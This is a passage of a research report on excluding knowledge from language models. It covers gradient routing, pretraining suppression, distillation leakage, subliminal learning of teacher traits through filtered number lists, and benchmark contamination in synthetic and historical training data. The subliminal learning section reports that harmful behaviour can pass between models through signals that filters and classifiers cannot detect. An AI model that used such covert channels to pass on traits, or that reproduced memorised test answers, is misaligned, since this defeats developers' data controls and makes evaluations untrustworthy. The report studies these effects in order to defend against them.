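Gradient routing, the approach behind GRAM, aims to make labelling mistakes do less damage than they do with a filter. For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which is the adjustment to each weight that would improve the model's predictions. Gradient routing blocks parts of this calculation so that text on the excluded subject mostly changes a reserved set of weights, which the developer later deletes.

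The original version, from Cloud and colleagues, blocks the signal that carries the gradient back through the network. According to Shilov and colleagues, this distorts the updates to other weights and still lets the general weights learn some of the excluded subject. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes the full gradient and then discards the part that would change the general weights. When the model trains on text confidently labelled as harmless, SGTM switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label updates all the weights.

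Much of the knowledge in unlabelled text still ends up in the reserved weights, because labelled examples have already specialised them in the subject. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it by training a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the excluded subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million tokens. The share that leaked through fell as the models grew, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

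To test resistance to fine-tuning, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and excluded biology. They then counted how many tokens of biology each model needed to catch up with an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
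| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM matched the broader filter while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered models had to read more than half that amount to catch up. SGTM also made training on general text about 5% less efficient, and a weaker model may learn more slowly. When the researchers stopped training a filtered model early so that it matched the SGTM model on general text, the two recovered at a similar rate in the later stages.

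GRAM, from Roland and colleagues, has a removable module for each subject. In their main experiment on real data, they let the general weights learn from about half of the batches on sensitive subjects, but not from the rest. They also switched on a random module for a fifth of the general batches, so that the model's general abilities would hold up whether or not a module was present. Unlabeled text trains the general weights and all the modules together.

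When only half the data had labels, a model whose modules the researchers had deleted predicted the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85%. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They also tried training on filtered text first and then adding a small set of extra weights for each subject. This worked about as well as GRAM when every text had a label, but no better than filtering when half had none.

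After fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens of an excluded subject, GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering, while the same training mostly reversed an unlearning method called MaxEnt. This was a mild test. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect at least partial recovery with more training text than they used. Larger models resisted better, but models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, so the result does not show how much full recovery would take. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

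### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

Filtering removes examples of a subject but does not train the model to do badly on it. Glarou and Jaggi added such training in a method called DETER. They removed the documents that were most medical, which made up 20% of the text, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. Unlearning often uses the same loss after training, but in DETER ordinary training continues between the gradient ascent steps and can repair damage to other subjects.

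The method depends on keeping the two kinds of step separate. Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients to guide the next adjustment, and DETER keeps a separate set for suppression. When the researchers used one set for both, the models at first seemed far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Performance in biology also fell much more than with separate averages.

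Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered documents.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering with RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
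| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

As models got larger, DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from needing 3 times as much text to reteach the filtered knowledge to needing 20 times as much. The researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the results across sizes aren't exactly comparable, but the gain is large at both of the bigger sizes. The models predicted general text almost as well as they would have without filtering. Performance on biology fell somewhat, though far less than on medicine.

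Labelling errors could harm DETER in two ways. If the classifier misses a medical document, the document stays in the ordinary training data, and suppression can counter it only if the effect carries over from other documents. If the classifier wrongly marks a harmless document as highly medical, the model is trained against its content instead of learning from it. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so it is unclear how much these errors matter. They found that suppressing only the medical words within documents preserved more biology knowledge but gave less resistance to relearning.

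The advantage also shrank with further fine-tuning. On medical questions, rather than the text of papers, the model trained with token filtering was initially easier to teach than the DETER model, but the two had converged by the end of a longer run, which was still only 0.08% as long as pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the amounts of text in the table are small in absolute terms. At the prices in the earlier calculation, training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would take about 40 seconds on one H100 and cost 4 cents.

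## What a student model absorbs from its teacher through distillation

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, because the small model is cheaper to run. The teacher may contain knowledge that developers want to keep out of the student. Some of this knowledge may appear explicitly in the teacher's output, where a filter can look for it. But distillation can also pass on things that nobody would find by reading the training examples.

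### What the student sees

A model scores every possible next token. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. In distillation on full probabilities, the student trains on the teacher's whole list of probabilities, which researchers call soft labels. In distillation on sampled text, the student trains only on the tokens picked.

If z_k is the score for answer k, the probability of that answer is

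p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The developer chooses τ, the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature near zero gives almost everything to the top answer. If q_k stands for the teacher's probabilities and p_k for the student's, the distillation loss is

loss = −Σ_k q_k · log p_k

This is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

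To see what the probabilities add, take the invented country of Quellin again. A developer has removed every mention of its capital, Dorvash, from the student's training data, but the teacher knows the city. The developer asks the teacher for Quellin's largest port, which is a different city, Meln. Suppose only three answers are possible:

| Answer | Teacher's score | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 4 |
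|---|---|---|---|
| Meln | 6 | 88% | 55% |
| Dorvash | 4 | 12% | 33% |
| Paris | 0 | 0.2% | 12% |

The teacher's answer is just "Meln", but its probabilities also show that it assigns Dorvash about 55 times the probability of Paris. A student trained on these probabilities learns to connect Dorvash with Quellin, although neither the question nor the answer mentions Dorvash. At the higher temperature, the second most likely answer has more effect on the loss.

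Sampled text carries the same information more slowly. If the developer asked the question 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, about 120 of the answers would be "Dorvash", and a filter that searched for the name would find them. If the software always picked the top answer, "Dorvash" would never appear.

### Memorised answers in soft labels

A student might guess some links between cities and countries from other knowledge. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) ruled this out in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* by using random data. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers and gave each sequence one of 1,000 labels at random. They trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorise the labels, then trained GPT-2 students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and tested the students on the rest.

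A student that had seen 20% of the sequences gave the right label for 21% of the others. A student that had seen 50% labelled 52% of the rest correctly, and one that had seen 80% labelled 65% correctly. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The only connection between the sequences' labels was that the same teacher had memorised them.

A simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher answers yes or no by computing a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. Each soft label reveals the exact sum for one example, whereas a yes-or-no answer would reveal only its sign. The student therefore gets one equation per example, with the teacher's 1,000 weights as the unknowns. With 1,000 equations, it can solve for all the weights and then reproduce every answer the teacher would give. A teacher of this size can memorise nearly 2,000 random answers. If it has memorised 1,500 and the student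 sees soft labels for 1,200 of them, the student can recover the other 300.

In another experiment, the teacher had memorised sums on a clock with 113 hours without learning the rule behind them. With enough soft labels, students correctly answered all the memorised sums that the researchers had withheld from them. But they did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen, so they had acquired its memorised answers and not the rule.

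Leaving a subject out of the prompts may not be enough to keep the student from learning it. In tests on small networks, students could still learn something about a label after researchers removed all its examples. Removing the label's entry from the other examples' soft labels reduced this learning much more. Setting the smallest probabilities in the soft labels to zero also reduced leakage. Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that the common practice of keeping only the few largest probabilities may prevent much of this transfer.

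All of this data was synthetic, and the withheld examples looked just like the ones the students saw. Traces of withheld knowledge may be much weaker when the two differ, for example when a teacher has memorized a laboratory protocol but the student trains only on its answers about cooking.

### Test answers from a contaminated teacher

Soft labels can also pass on the answers to a test. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, deliberately trained teachers on the questions and answers of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. They then trained students on other exam questions with a mixed loss:

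loss = (1 − α) · L_hard + α · L_soft

The loss term L_hard compares the student's answers with the correct ones, and L_soft compares the student's scores with the teacher's. The student never saw the GPQA benchmark during training. In one case, both models were cut-down versions of BERT, an early language model, with only two layers.

| What the student was trained on | Score on GPQA |
|---|---|
| Medical or reading exam questions, correct answers only | 25.8% |
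| Medical exam questions, teacher's scores | 73.9% |
| Reading exam questions, teacher's scores | 69.2% |
| Medical questions with random characters as the choices, teacher's scores | 56.6% |
| Medical questions with identical choices, teacher's scores | 50.0% |

A two-layer BERT can't work out graduate-level science, so the gain must have come from the contaminated teacher. Shared content explains little of the gain, since the students did well even when the answer choices were meaningless. The students probably copied the teacher's general way of turning a question and its choices into scores, and picked up the memorised answers in the process. Even 500 medical questions were enough for a score of 49%.

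The evidence is weaker for larger models. A LLaMA student with 3 billion weights scored 39.4% after distillation from a teacher that scored 100%. The comparison does not include a LLaMA student of the same size distilled from a clean teacher, so it is unclear how much of that score came from leakage.

A student can also learn test answers from its teacher by accident, if a developer uses a teacher whose training data is unknown. Searching the student's own training data for test questions would find nothing. Mansurov and colleagues recommend using teachers with documented training data, or keeping the test answers private.

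### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A hidden signal can also travel through sampled text. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this effect, which they call subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

In the main experiment, the teacher is a copy of a model with an added instruction to love owls. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and a program discards every reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23% to 38% of the replies. The researchers then fine-tune a second copy of the model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names owls more often than it did before the fine-tuning. The same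 method passed on harmful behaviour, and it also worked when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. They collected 30,000 replies from each teacher and trained each student on 10,000 that had passed the filter. Some of the largest effects involved politicians. Donald Trump appeared in about 0.06% of answers from a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers, and in about 78% of answers from a student whose teacher had been instructed to love him.

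A teacher's bias is hard to detect in the numbers themselves. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

A copy of the teacher's model can still help identify the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make the model most likely to write the lists it had written. In theory, with enough data, no other instruction fits better than the original. Their search produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

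### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that makes it better at some task. The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs. To a first approximation, this step can't make the student worse at the teacher's task, and it will usually make it better.

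The proof sketch below uses squared error as the imitation loss and follows the reasoning in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026).

1. Let g be the gradient of the task loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The teacher's step goes the opposite way, so it changes the weights by δ = −c·g, where c is a small positive number.
2. On any input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jδ. Here J is a table showing how strongly each output depends on each weight.
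3. The student still has the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about Jδ. One step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by η·JᵀJδ, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped.
4. The overlap between the two changes is δ·(η·JᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖². A squared length is never negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's step.
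5. Since g = −δ/c, the student's task loss changes by about −(η/c)‖Jδ‖², which is zero or less.

The argument works even if the inputs are unrelated to the task, but it requires both models to start with the same weights. If they started with different weights, the same change in weights would have a different effect on each model, and step 3 would fail.

Training on sampled text gives the same step on average, plus noise, if the developer samples from the teacher's full probabilities and doesn't filter the results. But the theorem covers only one step, and real fine-tuning takes thousands.

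Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a longer training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used small networks with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

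On 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed slightly in a direction that would improve digit recognition. The overlap averaged less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but over many steps it added up to an ability to recognize digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update, accuracy fell to chance, while the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

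Such transfer may be weaker when the student imitates answers to an ordinary task. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested ordinary networks for comparison with quantum ones. They trained teachers to recognise digits and clothing but to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match only the teachers' digit outputs. Almost none of the confusion passed between convolutional networks, a common design for images. In a simpler, narrow network, the student made the error at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and that share was lower in wider networks.

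### What the numbers carry

In language models, the signal seems to be a general shift in internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in a roughly constant direction. Researchers call such a direction a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activity can change what the model does. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activity in a closely aligned direction.

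To test whether these shifts cause the effect, Blank and colleagues cancelled the teacher's shift while it was writing the numbers. A student trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead cancelled the student's shift after training, more than half of its preference disappeared.

This account helps predict which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that those passed to students were mostly ones the researchers could also produce by adding the vector directly. In Qwen2.5, neither method produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Students also picked up random vectors from their teachers, but these had no recognisable meaning.

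A single list of numbers carries very little information about the preference. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each list by how much more likely the biased instruction made it. The correlation between this score and the immediate effect of training on the list was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted lists into groups by score and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's score and the student's total shift was 0.77 to 0.85.

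The student also picks up the teacher's preference imprecisely. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how much more likely the student became to give each of the 30 as its answer. Instructing a teacher to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". The teacher's own favourite gained the most in 25% of cases, compared with 3% if the gains had been random, so the student learns something specific as well as a general tendency.

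### Failures to reproduce the effect

Some models show little or no subliminal learning. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral, a model with 8 billion weights, and a weaker effect in Gemma than in Qwen. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues found that number lists raised the average probability of the teacher's animal by 9.1 percentage points in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model but by only 0.8 in Llama 3. With step-by-step math solutions instead of numbers, the rise was 0.3 points in the same Qwen model and 13.3 in Gemma. A model that shows little effect with one kind of data may therefore show a larger effect with another.

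The method of fine-tuning also matters. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A LoRA's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA.

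Even the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, can affect how strongly a student shows its teacher's trait. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen, using its default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With no system prompt, at the same LoRA rank, it mentioned them in 13%.

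These results show that the effect is fragile in open language models, but calling it an "artifact" in general goes too far. The digit networks were trained without LoRA, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also recovered the teacher's trait from number lists that had no effect on a student. When they added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the weights that represent its input tokens, some models that had seemed unaffected began to acquire the preference. The lists had contained the signal, but ordinary fine-tuning had failed to pick it up.

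Yanagisawa and colleagues suppressed most of the effect by penalising changes to the student's outputs early in training, then gradually removing the penalty. This reduced the average rise in the number experiments from 3.0 points to 0.2. But when Kitkana and Arora tried the same approach on their digit networks, the students still recognised 49% of digits, compared with 55% without it.

### Paraphrases and different models

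Rewriting text doesn't reliably remove a hidden preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated text, and a student trained on the paraphrases could acquire the same preference. The student could acquire it even when the original text contradicted the preference. Of the five preferences tested, two transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The study used only GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student.

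*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, however, cites work by Schrodi and colleagues in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. The results are compatible if the biased teacher's word choices carry the preference. A biased teacher adds those choices when it paraphrases clean text, but paraphrasing text that it wrote can replace them. Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased only the questions, not the biased teacher's answers, which may be why the effect often survived.

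The effect is usually much weaker between different models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen teacher told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting was run only once, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

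Blank and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of effect a steering vector can have. It may change the meaning of what a model writes, in a way that other models can recognise. It may also cause quirks specific to that model, such as slightly favouring certain numbers, and these are of little use to other models. Ordinary prose can carry both kinds of effect, which fits a result by Draganov and colleagues, cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, in which traits passed between model families through natural language.

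### From preferences to facts

Nearly all the evidence for subliminal learning in language models concerns traits and preferences, which are easier to pass on than facts. The student already has a concept of an owl, so training only has to make "owl" a more likely answer. To learn from lists of numbers that Dorvash is the capital of Quellin, a student whose earlier training data contained neither name would have to form a new, exact association. A general shift in activity could hardly carry hundreds of such associations, and Zhao and Zhong's results suggest that it blurs even the difference between emerald and green.

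The theorem doesn't rule out the transfer of facts, because reciting a fact is a task like any other. But it gives only the direction of the student's first step, not how far the student will get. The digit experiment shows that a student can learn a whole skill from meaningless outputs, at least if it is a small network that sees the teacher's exact probabilities.

The experiments with soft labels are more relevant to facts. Behrens and Zdeborová tested arbitrary associations, which include many facts, and Mansurov and colleagues tested the answers to a real exam. So a developer who wants to keep a subject out of a student has more reason to worry about training it on a knowledgeable teacher's full probabilities than on lists of numbers the teacher generated.

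It would be riskier to fine-tune a copy of a filtered model on the missing subject, perhaps for a vetted laboratory, and then use that copy to teach the public version. The two models would share a starting point, as the theorem requires. None of these studies tested whether dangerous facts would pass from the copy to the public version.

### Distillation that leaves knowledge behind

Distillation can also help to remove knowledge. A model that has been through unlearning often retains knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs, and a new model trained to imitate those outputs may not learn it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using models with 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to be removed.

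They began with an ideal case. They trained a reference model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match its outputs on both English and Korean until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. A third model, which had started from random weights and been trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Matching the reference model's outputs had hidden the bilingual model's knowledge of Korean without removing it, whereas the third model had never had that knowledge.

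Lee and colleagues then replaced the ideal teacher with models that had unlearned Korean through gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when given text from the forget set. In each case, a student that started from random weights resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and sometimes almost as well as a model trained without Korean.

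Distillation protected less well against relearning when the teacher had unlearned poorly. In a similar experiment, models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After unlearning with RMU, the teacher still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems and only 62% of the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% after MaxEnt. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt teacher's student, but better than the RMU teacher.

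Whether distillation passes on excluded knowledge or removes it therefore depends partly on what the teacher's outputs reveal. Starting the student from random weights does not keep out knowledge that shows in those outputs. In the example with 1,000 weights, the student can solve for the teacher's weights wherever it starts. Applying unlearning to the teacher first removes most of that information from its outputs, so a new student has little to rebuild the knowledge from.

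The student's starting weights also affect what it absorbs. A student that starts from the teacher's own weights may keep the hidden knowledge, and one that starts from the teacher's earlier weights can pick up signals that would have little effect on another model.

Lee and colleagues varied the starting weights directly. Their method, UNDO, damages an unlearned model and then trains it to imitate its undamaged self. The damaged weights are

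θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. At α = 0, the model keeps its weights, and when α and β are both 1, it starts from scratch. As α increased, the models became harder to retrain on the forgotten subject, but repairing them took more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have required labels for all of it.

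In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, after it had unlearned the biology or cybersecurity part of WMDP. The models became more resistant to relearning in every case, but their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they trained the models too little to repair the damage, because they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining did. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would do most of the necessary training anyway.

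## Excluded content in text written by other models

A model can acquire another model's knowledge even when its developer isn't trying to distil that model. Developers now train models on synthetic data, which is text such as exercises, summaries and conversations that models have generated. If the model that generated the text has knowledge the developer excluded, the text can reintroduce it in different words.

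Suppose a test maker posts a set of programming problems online, with a canary string at the top of the file and a licence that forbids training on the problems. One problem asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. A model that has seen the problem might write this exercise: "Maya has a list of race scores. Write a function that finds the runner-up's score." The exercise sets the same task but lacks most of what a filter could have recognised, including the canary string and the original wording.

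| What the new text lacks | The filter that would have used it |
|---|---|
| The source's web address | A list of blocked sites, such as those that host tests |
| The source's date | A cutoff that drops everything written after a given day |
| The licence | A check that the developer may use the text |
| The canary string | A search for the string |
| The original wording | A search for matching runs of words, or the removal of duplicates |

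A classifier that filters by subject could still catch a reworded virology paper, but it can't help with Maya's exercise, because the developer wants the model to learn programming.

Rewriting also gives excluded content more chances to get past a filter. If the filter has a 99% chance of catching each text with that content, independently of the others, one page has a 1% chance of getting through. If a model restates the page in 20 exercises, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18%.

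### Test questions in generated exercises

The best-documented cases involve programming tests. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) examined evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 programming requests with model-written answers. Many of the requests were equivalent to questions in HumanEval, a widely used test of short Python functions. When the researchers added evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data of Command R Refresh, a model from their company, Cohere, the model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and by 2% on MBPP.

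The score on a comparison test of 161 new problems did not change. People with experience of competitive programming had written the test without copying from websites or language models. This suggests that the gain on HumanEval was specific to problems like those in evol-instruct. But the new test is also harder, and practice on easy exercises may not help with hard ones.

Matton and colleagues could not tell how the overlap arose. Someone may have used test questions as examples when prompting a model to write exercises. The overlap could also be a coincidence, since there are only so many short, self-contained programming problems and a large synthetic set may cover most of them.

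A model can also supply a test question from memory. The researchers gave a commercial system fragments of HumanEval questions too vague to define a task, and it returned the test's solution exactly. They also describe a possible route through usage records, in which outsiders test a company's model with benchmark questions, sometimes reworded, and the company later trains on a sample of those conversations.

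Starting from data that has already been filtered seems to help. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) compared its generated training code with 1,364 test tasks and found almost no contamination. The paper attributes this partly to its source datasets, whose makers had already removed test questions. However, it measured similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one piece of code into another, so it would miss a solution written differently.

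Developers also search synthetic data for test questions after generating it. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a search for matching runs of words across all the collected and generated data used to train Mify-Coder. It reports that the search had perfect recall and could detect rewritten questions as well as copies. Measured recall depends on how heavily the questions in the trial were rewritten. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' methods and tested them on rewordings from real training data. Their reproduction of the method Anthropic had used for Claude Opus 4.5 caught 0.78% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04% of the MBPP duplicates.

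Rewordings may also inflate scores across more of a test than copies do. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the MBPP questions. Its score rose by 17 points on those questions but by only 2 on the other half. Training on rewordings instead raised the scores on the two halves by 9 and 7 points. The scores have standard errors of about 3.4 points, so the difference between 2 and 7 points on the second half is uncertain. On MuSR, the test of reasoning about stories, copies and rewordings worked equally well. If the MBPP pattern is real, a tester who compared leaked and unleaked questions after training on rewordings would find little difference and might wrongly conclude that the leak had no effect.

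Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, argue that leaked knowledge of this kind is widespread. They had one copy of a model pass on a test question and another copy answer it. With several models, the second copy sometimes answered better when given several deliberately damaged versions of the question than when given one complete version. They believe the fragments triggered memories of leaked questions. The evidence is weak because they used only 100 questions, and several versions of a question may help for ordinary reasons, such as one clarifying what another leaves vague.

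### Models that should know nothing after a certain year

Some researchers train models only on old text, for example to test whether a model could have predicted later events. Leaks are easy to recognise in these models. A model limited to text from before 1931 should not be able to describe the United Nations, but the 13-billion-weight model in *Introducing talkie* can give some details about it and about the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name the president in 1936 and some of the laws he had signed.

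Wrong dates are a common cause of excluded knowledge getting back in. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. It still generated a statement that Czechoslovakia had become a republic in 1918. The researchers traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, because the library catalogue dated every volume to 1882, the year the series began. An earlier version of the model contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a journal of the House of Representatives that the catalogue dated to 1789.

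Dating texts was even harder in *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), which aimed to train a model of classical Chinese on nothing written after 1840. The available collections give no publication dates, so Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, the resulting model correctly supplied the next, which came into use only after the cutoff.

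An old book can also contain newer writing. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and checked the records of 3,978 documents from the Internet Archive for signs of later origin. Thirteen were scans from collections of modern editions still in copyright. They contained no obviously modern vocabulary, and none had been caught using the archive's date field. Kocur removed these, but one library had classified translations by the period of the original, and the corpus still includes a 1930s translation of Proust and 79 translations still in copyright.

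These later translations make up only 0.04% of the corpus, but that is about 9 MB of text, nearly as much as the French that got into GPT-2's training data. Counting every text from this library that might be later raises the share to at most 0.38%. A stricter filter could also have removed genuine older texts, since they can contain words and dates that look modern. The word for telephone appears in 72,719 of the documents Kocur collected, and one from 1908 describes a loan running until 1968.

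Modern AI models introduce later knowledge more directly. The talkie team needed software to turn scanned pages into text. Older programs make so many mistakes that a model trained on their output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Newer programs based on AI models are more accurate, but the team found that they sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. A page from an 1890 book can therefore be correctly dated and still contain something nobody knew in 1890.

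Excluded content can also get in when a historical model is taught to hold a conversation, because old books contain few suitable examples. The maker of Mr. Chatterbox, a small model trained on Victorian books, tried plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw but did not find enough dialogue, so he had Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini write conversations for the fine-tuning. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, observes that this weakens the claim that the model had no training material from after 1899.

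The talkie team took its first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. It then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers and trained the model to earn higher grades. Finally, it fine-tuned talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Grading passes on preferences more readily than facts, but it still affected talkie's style. After this training, the 7-billion-weight version answered in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles.

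Luo and colleagues went further to keep modern language out of the answers. Every word in an answer had to come from the old passage it was based on, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people reviewed them for later knowledge. The researchers then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions, which gave them 287,860 more examples. This reduced the influence of modern models but didn't remove it, because a modern model still helped choose which examples to keep.

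### Measuring what got through

The simplest check is to search the training text for words that should not be there. Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 re-sort the Chinese books by date and deleted paragraphs with late reign names or other modern markers. Claude produced only labels, so none of its writing entered the corpus. Most of the markers no longer appeared at all, but this showed only that the deletion had worked. A search for different markers found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

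Researchers can also ask the model questions. Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The table shows how often each model gave correct, specific information that wasn't in the question. A model's cutoff is the last year its training data should cover.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before conversation training | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
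| talkie, after conversation training | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, before conversation training | 1913 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, after conversation training | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Mr. Chatterbox's low score on later events means little, because it could hardly recall earlier ones either. The number of later events talkie knew about rose from roughly three to nine of 1,025 after conversation training. Claude may have introduced some of this knowledge, but talkie also became about six times as good at recalling events it was supposed to know. Better recall of what had already leaked into its pretraining data would be enough to explain the rise.

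A third method measures how badly a model predicts descriptions of events, in bits per byte:

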